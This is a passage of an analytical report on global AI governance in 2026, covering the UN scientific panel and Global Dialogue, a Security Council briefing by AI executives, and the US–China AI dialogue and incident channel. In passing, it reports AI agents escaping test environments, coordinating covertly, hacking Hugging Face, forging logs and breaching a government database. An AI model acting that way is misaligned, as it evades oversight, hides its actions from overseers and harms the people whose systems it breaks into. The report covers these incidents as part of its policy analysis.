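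Governments also wanted to limit UN agencies' influence over the panel. These agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and Oweke says that some have given self-serving advice about the rules. UN staff are therefore supposed to handle the panel's logistics but not influence its conclusions. A week after the preliminary report appeared, the researchers Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique arguing that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

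Scientists write the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, but governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. A full cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has become more divided. The AI panel, which doesn't need governments to approve its findings, took four months. It probably could not have published a warning about safeguards that quickly if every government had needed to approve the wording, especially with the United States opposed to the panel's existence. But because no government has endorsed the findings, any of them can ignore the report without contradicting itself.

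The AI panel can also write short briefs between annual reports, though these get less scientific scrutiny. In September 2026, as the General Assembly opened, it published a brief describing how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The brief came out two months after the incident, which is very quick for the UN.

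### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, records delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The co-chairs' figures seem more reliable because the co-chairs ran the meeting, and the EU's figures may include people attending two other large digital conferences in Geneva that week.

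The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, who was a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Union's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom on rules.

Six months of consultations before the meeting had produced over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. The governments' choice makes sense for countries with no frontier developers, which cannot make an American or Chinese model safer but can ask for computing power, training and a share of the economic benefits. It also means that most UN members would not necessarily impose limits on AI even if the two leading powers let them.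 A fund for capacity-building would probably attract more votes than a cap on training AI models.

The co-chairs reported only "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Participants broadly agreed that countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, and that differences in infrastructure, data and skills will decide who benefits. The summary also calls for protecting children and human rights. These are participants' views, and governments did not promise to act on them.

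The most practical idea was the UN's "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this would involve common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that different countries can read. A developer in a small country could then show that it complies with several sets of rules without paying for separate tests. Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot bind the United States or China.

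The Global Dialogue will hold its second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Governments have not yet mandated a third session. Around the time of the second, they will review the Global Digital Compact under a new Secretary-General, who may care less about AI than Guterres did.

### Washington's refusal and Beijing's support

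The American position has changed since 2024. The Biden administration wrote the first AI resolution and convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024. The Trump administration opposes even UN work that imposes no obligations on the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that a good future with AI depended on free citizens and sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management.

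American officials support some international uses of AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. That system would help enforce a ban on biological weapons but would not regulate AI itself.

The United States repeated this message a year later. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records.

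Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position, according to Gold (2026) in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. But the White House was not completely alone. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI in advance, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Russia told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental and run by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Russia, as well as the United States, might therefore veto a Security Council order to limit AI.

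China supports a UN role. At the September 2025 meeting, its vice foreign minister said countries urgently needed a consensus on global AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). China again called for shared governance a year later, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

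It is hard to tell how much of this support would remain if there were a real proposal. China has not proposed a UN text that would limit what its own developers may train, and its 2024 resolution was about access. While the United States refuses any control, China can back the UN without giving anything up and gain goodwill among developing countries. It has also founded its own AI cooperation organisation, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the UN alone. Still, Chinese officials have repeatedly said that international oversight is acceptable in principle, and other governments could hold them to that if the United States changed its position.

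### The Security Council hears the companies

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed at the South Korean meeting of September 2025 about whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules. The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

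France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database, which helped France's case.

Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Besides licensing, he wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

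Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure to have secure channels for sharing information about threats, and a fast system for classifying and reporting incidents. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

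Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was more worried about concentration. When his team tried to defend the company against OpenAI's agents in July, the safeguards in closed American models blocked the team's requests, so the team used an open-weight Chinese model. He asked the Council to consider making companies share full agent traces (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did) and to encourage wider use of open-source tools.

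Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed cooperation in three steps. Countries would start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to evaluate frontier models and check whether others kept their commitments. Finally, they would adopt global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify one another of serious incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases that summer in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests, as Stanciuc notes in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026).

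Starting with the easiest agreement makes sense if each success makes the next one more likely. But a ban on AI-made biological weapons would add little to the law, since the Biological Weapons Convention already covers such weapons however they are made. The convention also shows the risk of stopping after the first step, since its parties still have no inspectorate after more than fifty years. Amodei's second step is much harder because governments would have to let others learn something about their most advanced models, which creates the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. If verification failed, countries could still agree on testing standards, but they would have to trust one another to apply them.

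The executives also had commercial interests. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily do the extensive testing that Altman and Amodei want, and both of their companies sell closed models. Delangue's company depends on open ones. These interests help explain why developing countries listened with some suspicion. They don't make the warnings wrong, however, and rules that slowed frontier development would cost OpenAI and Anthropic money.

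Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, expressed that suspicion most clearly. He agreed that people must keep control over AI, and he took seriously Amodei's proposal, made eleven days earlier, for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier development. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies, and that safety measures must not become a way to deny others technology. His complaint resembles the one that states without nuclear weapons made in the 1960s, when the superpowers asked them to forgo nuclear weapons while keeping their own.

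The meeting was a briefing, so members did not vote on these requests. The United States could have vetoed any attempt to make one binding.

### Talk, evidence and access

Neither the UN's scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue can order anyone to stop developing AI. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. This lack of authority is a larger problem than slowness, which critics of the UN often raise. The Stimson Center complains that diplomats designed many of the UN's procedures in the age of telegrams. The criticism is fair for the dialogue, which meets for two days a year, but the panel has worked about as fast as a body of forty scientists can.

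Oweke, who helped create both UN bodies, does not expect them to make a material difference in the short run. Governments could give the bodies more power only when they review them in 2027 or 2028. He thinks it will be extremely hard to persuade the United States to value the UN's role. Experts at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues convened in July also doubted that the General Assembly would produce substantive results unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues.

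Defenders of the UN's work do not usually claim that it constrains anyone yet. At an event described by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator argued that meetings such as the dialogue can set a direction while regulation catches up. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, says that countries should handle most AI rules nationally where they can, and that the UN should concentrate on cross-border issues such as monitoring AI incidents.

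The UN has the best record on evidence. A government with no AI safety institute can now use an assessment that it could not have paid for, and the panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack gave all governments the same account of it. But Keohane and Martin expect rivals to cooperate because of information about what the other side is doing, and the panel's job is to summarise existing research. It cannot enter an American or Chinese laboratory, so the two governments that most need reassurance about each other learn little from it that they could not find out themselves.

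The UN has done much less to widen access to AI than governments asked for. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still urging support for a capacity-building fund in September 2026, two years after the advisory body recommended one. Chinese companies have probably done more for access by releasing open-weight models.

The case for the UN's legitimacy starts with the 118 countries that belonged to none of the earlier initiatives. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the Assembly that AI will affect every state and so needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". In that September's debate, 128 speakers raised AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier, but they wanted different things. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Nigeria's vice president said his country would not surrender its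 technological future "to paranoia". The UN can give a rule wide support once governments have agreed on one, but they have not agreed on limits to AI.

Human control over AI is the obvious candidate for the kind of spreading norm that Finnemore and Sikkink would look for. Bengio and Dar both called for it in the Security Council, and the next day Xi used similar words beside Trump at the White House. The UN deserves little credit for Xi's wording, because China had already included the phrase in its own AI initiative in 2023. No government or company has publicly dropped a planned model because of a UN resolution, the panel's report or the dialogue.

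The UN's first practical result on AI may be incident reporting. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for common rules on it, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. The United States proposed a similar arrangement that week, but directly to China.

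## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, the United States proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. They had first agreed to hold official talks on AI almost three years earlier, but they still have not signed an agreement on the subject. The public record consists of a few sentences that one or both governments published after meetings, along with remarks by officials. The difference between the two kinds of source matters because a government can hardly disown a sentence it has published, but it is not committed to anything by what another country's minister says in a television interview.

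| Meeting | Official statements | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Both: government talks on AI | A promise to keep AI out of drones and nuclear command |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no joint text | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China's foreign ministry: an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
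| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Both: an AI dialogue and an incident channel | A US idea that AI companies should police themselves |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI |

### Three meetings under Biden

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the White House's summary, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". China's summary listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the presidents were about to promise to keep AI out of autonomous drones and nuclear command, but neither summary included such a promise.

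Officials then met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the delegations as mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Beijing may have considered those topics relevant, since its summary recorded an objection to American restrictions on Chinese AI and support for the UN as the main channel for governing the technology. The American summary mentioned China's misuse of AI. The two governments held no second session before Biden left office.

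Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' summaries, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

### Nuclear decisions: Lima and the General Assembly

The Lima sentence is the closest the two governments have come to a written limit on how either may use AI. It required little new from the United States, which had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. China had not publicly made such a promise before. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the real negotiation was over the timing and setting of the announcement.

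The sentence covers only the final decision. An early-warning system that uses AI to interpret satellite images could mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond could order a launch because of that mistake, and a human would still have made the decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty had to judge that the alarm was false.

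A 2025 General Assembly resolution addressed more of this problem by covering AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, which carry information to leaders as well as orders from them. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight and to include this in their published policies. About 115 states voted for it and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States. China abstained.

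The American vote is hard to explain on substance, because the 2022 review had already covered the information that reaches a president. It is more consistent with the Trump administration's general opposition to UN work on AI. China's abstention also sits uneasily with its stated wish for the UN to lead. Both countries still support the narrower Lima sentence, since neither has disowned it, but neither formally supports the broader text.

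Nobody can check compliance with either text. An inspector would have to see the software inside another country's nuclear command, and governments would be very reluctant to give a rival that access. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections that reveal too much applies fully here. Both promises therefore depend on each government's own, probably strong, interest in not letting a machine start a nuclear war.

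### How the talks resumed

The AI talks lapsed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander date their revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. The company gave selected organisations access to Mythos to strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request.

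Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" as the main diplomatic result. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would also set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state groups. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not describe it in Bessent's terms. According to a Fudan University commentary (2026), the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

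The two governments planned a dialogue for mid-September, the first official US–China talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also wanted to raise distillation, the training of one model on another's output. In June Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the talks were important, and saw them as a major result for the coming summit.

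In the end, AI was one item in a day of trade talks. Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in one short sentence at the end. Roytburg reports that four days later China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. That description left out the earlier talks in Geneva.

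### One agreement, two names

Xi was at the White House that same week, and each government then published its own list of results, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each list describes the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, and the passages match closely except in the places below.

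| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" (SI) is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it, but the Chinese list does not contain the term. The Trump administration clearly uses SI for the whole technology, so the two names probably cover the same things. But superintelligence ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human, which by most definitions does not yet exist, so a literal-minded official could argue that a hack by today's AI agents is not an SI incident. A channel meant to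 prevent misunderstanding should not depend on readers knowing how the administration uses the term.

The dates in the two texts differ slightly, so an October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts record an agreement to establish the channel, but do not state that it was working in September.

The two governments took more care in 2015, when they published almost identical versions of their promise on commercial hacking. Each side could accuse the other of breaking that promise. The 2026 passage sets no rule on conduct, which may be why nobody minded the differences between its two versions.

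### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that he had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks.

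Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump listed farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for more cooperation. The account does not cover military decisions or the incident channel.

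Accounts of the Shenzhen meetings describe no separate session of the AI dialogue, and neither government had announced a date for one in the week before. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article that the Chinese magazine Caixin published on 24 November, still carried a caption describing the next exchange as due that month. By contrast, China's commerce ministry promptly announced that the Board of Trade, another body the presidents set up this year, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The AI exchange seems either to have been reduced to a few minutes of the leaders' hour-long meeting or to have been delayed. In either case, neither government has published any decision from it.

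A day after the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

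Bessent gave different versions of it in the same interview. One version, "any military decisions", would cover a drone choosing a single target. He also said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An army could satisfy this last version while using thousands of autonomous drones, as long as a general ordered the operation, which is already how every army works.

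If the two presidents did agree on the broad version, they could easily have recorded it at the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, which was in its last hours on the day of the interview. But the United States was among the states seeking a weaker mandate there. Most likely, Trump and Xi expressed a shared sentiment about human control, and Bessent described it as an agreement. Xi's published words are compatible with this, but no one could use them to accuse China of a breach.

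### What an incident channel needs

Hotlines and warning arrangements are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. A message is useful only if both sides have agreed beforehand what deserves a warning, who sends and receives it, what it contains and what each side does next. None of these details are public for the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The only hint is that the US proposed a channel for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

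The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting incidents. Chen reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the company and forged logs to hide their activity. Washington would have had no reason to tell Beijing under a rule that covers only attacks on the other country. If the rule covered any loss of control over a frontier model, it would have had to report at once, since nobody could be sure where the agents would go next. Officials might stop reading the warnings if a low threshold produced too many, but a high threshold might produce none until after the damage.

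The choice of staff matters because an AI incident usually starts inside a company. The US government knows when its own navy moves, but it may learn of a runaway agent only when the developer reports it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database in June, and the Australian prime minister disclosed it in September. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A channel between governments cannot be faster than the reports it depends on. Bessent and He, who negotiated the arrangement, run economic policy, and neither has said which agency would answer an urgent call at night.

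A useful warning would describe what the model did, which networks it reached, whether it was still running and how to recognise its traces. But those details could show a rival how to cause the same failure, or which American or Chinese systems were open to attack. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that had launched a cyberattack could also use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

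The hardest part of an incident channel may be deciding what each side must do after an alert. The sender's obvious duty is to stop the model, which is possible if the model runs only on its developer's computers. No government can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, the kind that most Chinese companies release. The receiving side could promise to wait a set number of hours before retaliating, but it would have to trust the sender's explanation while its own networks were under attack.

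Some people close to the Chinese negotiators recognise these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on Yuyuan Tantian, a blog linked to Chinese state media, says the channel cannot remain a verbal promise. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. A person involved in the talks told the blog that the two sides had very little time in September and planned to deal with specifics in November.

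### The hotline and the rules at sea

The best-known precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone because leaders can misunderstand each other more easily in conversation. Operators staffed it around the clock and tested it constantly.

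The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. The Soviets could otherwise have taken them for an intervention in the war. Nobody had defined in advance which events required a message, but Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and could see how it would look to Moscow.

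A September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for AI incidents because it dealt with accidents. The two countries promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to make it harmless. Each country also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk.

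| | US–Soviet arrangements, 1963 and 1971 | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A possible nuclear detonation or unexplained warning that could lead to war | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Staff | Operators on duty day and night | Not public |
| Message | Written text, each side in its own language | Not public |
| Duty after an alert | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless | Not public |

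The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 went beyond warnings and regulated how US and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other. They had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. The agreement barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and required them to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. Naval officers from both countries met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

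This agreement is good evidence that rivals can change dangerous conduct without limiting their forces or admitting inspectors. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's prediction, since each captain could see whether the other was pointing a gun at him. An AI equivalent might bar both governments from releasing autonomous hacking agents into each other's hospitals or power grids. The victim could often see the damage but would find it much harder to tell whose agent had caused it or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

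### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had their own crisis lines since 1998, and their record is much worse. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing with authority to talk. The two defence ministries added a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call with his counterpart.

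China has also cut off contacts deliberately, as in August 2022, when it cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In 2014 the two militaries had agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before that. China replies that the United States creates the danger by sending spy planes towards its coast.

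Equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. Chinese officers seldom have permission to speak for the government in a crisis, and Beijing has tended to treat contact as something the other side must earn. Some Chinese analysts also argue that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and so encourage more of them. According to Xinhua, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which suggests that they still see a gap in their crisis communication.

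There is some reason to expect that calls on an AI channel would be answered more reliably than calls about encounters at sea, because both countries need the warnings. Most of the encounters at sea involve American forces near China, so warnings about them mainly protect the United States. A runaway AI agent could come from a company in either country and do harm in the other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that Chinese officials doubt whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, which gives them a reason to want warnings. But if an AI incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan, when the channel would matter most, calls would probably go unanswered again.

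The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a multilateral alternative. States adopted it through the IAEA within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, about which the Soviet Union said nothing for two days. It requires a party that has an accident to notify other states that could be affected and to give details such as the time, place and nature of the release. The United States and China both joined the convention, but their AI channel does not require them to notify a third country, even if an AI agent is inside that country's hospitals.

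### Chips, minerals and the trade truce

The AI talks depend on the same officials and summits as the trade talks, and both deal with the two countries' export controls, which are national rules restricting the sale of goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. China, which controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, restricted their export in 2025. These metals go into magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines.

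Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025. It capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China promised to effectively eliminate its rare earth controls and stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the presidents extended it to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

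Xi also wanted looser chip controls but has not got them. Roytburg says this was one of his main requests in September. In December 2025 Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was building its own. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs and the unfinished tariff deal among the main threats to the détente.

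The US has also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It later lifted the order for Fable, but in July it still limited the stronger Mythos to approved American users. American experts can discuss testing methods with Chinese counterparts without giving them the model, but the Chinese side would have to take the results on trust.

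MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. They argue that the talks should not become a way to weaken the controls, and that the United States should not use the talks to slow Chinese AI or to press China to give up open models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants much tighter controls, similarly says that tightening them would not rule out cooperation on safety.

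Keeping the AI talks separate from chip export controls suits the United States, which is content with the present controls. China objected to them at the Geneva session on AI, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says Beijing used the May summit partly to head off new ones. From China's point of view, the United States denies it chips on national security grounds, then offers to discuss shared risks, and so wants cooperation only where it suits American interests. The talks may therefore stay separate from the chip controls only as long as they don't require China to give anything up.

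Linking AI to trade puts the subject on both presidents' agenda and gives each side something to lose if it ignores a warning. But the dialogue could collapse if the trade truce does. The regular meetings under the 2015 cyber agreement stopped in 2017, shortly before the tariff conflict began, and commercial hacking was rising again by 2018.

### The case that this is a beginning

Supporters of the talks do not expect a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that specialists from both countries regularly discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for these risks and what it does about them, then act on its own without asking for anything in return. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.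 Limits on releasing models might come much later, once the two sides trust each other more.

Arms control began in a similar way. The hotline memorandum came about six weeks before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the 1971 agreement on accidents came eight months before the first limits on missiles. The small steps may not have caused the large ones, because the same leaders and the same fear of war led to both. But negotiators got used to each other, and each side learned that the other would keep a minor promise. Fearon's model also suggests that narrow agreements should come first, since neither side has much reason to hold out for better terms on them.

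Both governments' political positions have also shifted considerably. The Trump administration, which rejects international control of AI, held no official AI dialogue with China in its first year, but less than six months after the Mythos announcement it was proposing an alert system to Beijing. China, which prefers to present itself as a supporter of the UN on AI, accepted a bilateral channel. If the meeting planned for December takes place, the two presidents will have met four times in one year, giving officials unusually frequent deadlines.

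### The case that it limits nothing

These talks do not require any company in either country to train, test or release a model differently, and they do not cover chips, data centres or weapons. Chen reports that in early September, shortly before the New York meeting, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 text that discourages governments from writing rules specifically for AI. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the time, the two governments were therefore closer to agreeing not to regulate AI than to regulating it together.

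Bessent defended the arrangement by saying that competition is unrelated to a promise to keep humans involved in military operations. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said American companies' technological lead was the best defence against them. A government that thinks this way can share warnings but has little reason to accept a limit that would let China catch up.

Other observers had wanted more. McGuire thinks the talks should seek agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected less but hoped for red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander say both aims go too far for now. They are probably right about what was achievable in 2026, but their own proposal would let each government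 do whatever it had already planned, so it has no depth as Downs and colleagues define the term.

The sceptics have the stronger case about the present. Since 2023, the two governments have named something that either must not do only in the Lima statement, which repeated existing American policy and a restraint that China probably had no wish to break. The channel is also unproven as a source of information, because neither government has reported a test of it. Faster warnings make a deal easier to keep in the repeated game, but the United States and China have no deal on AI.

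The argument about the future is more open, and it will probably depend on administrative details. If each government named a responsible agency, defined an incident and sent a test message, that would be better evidence that an incident channel was beginning than another statement about human control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce runs out.

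## Rival coalitions and the states left out of a two-power deal

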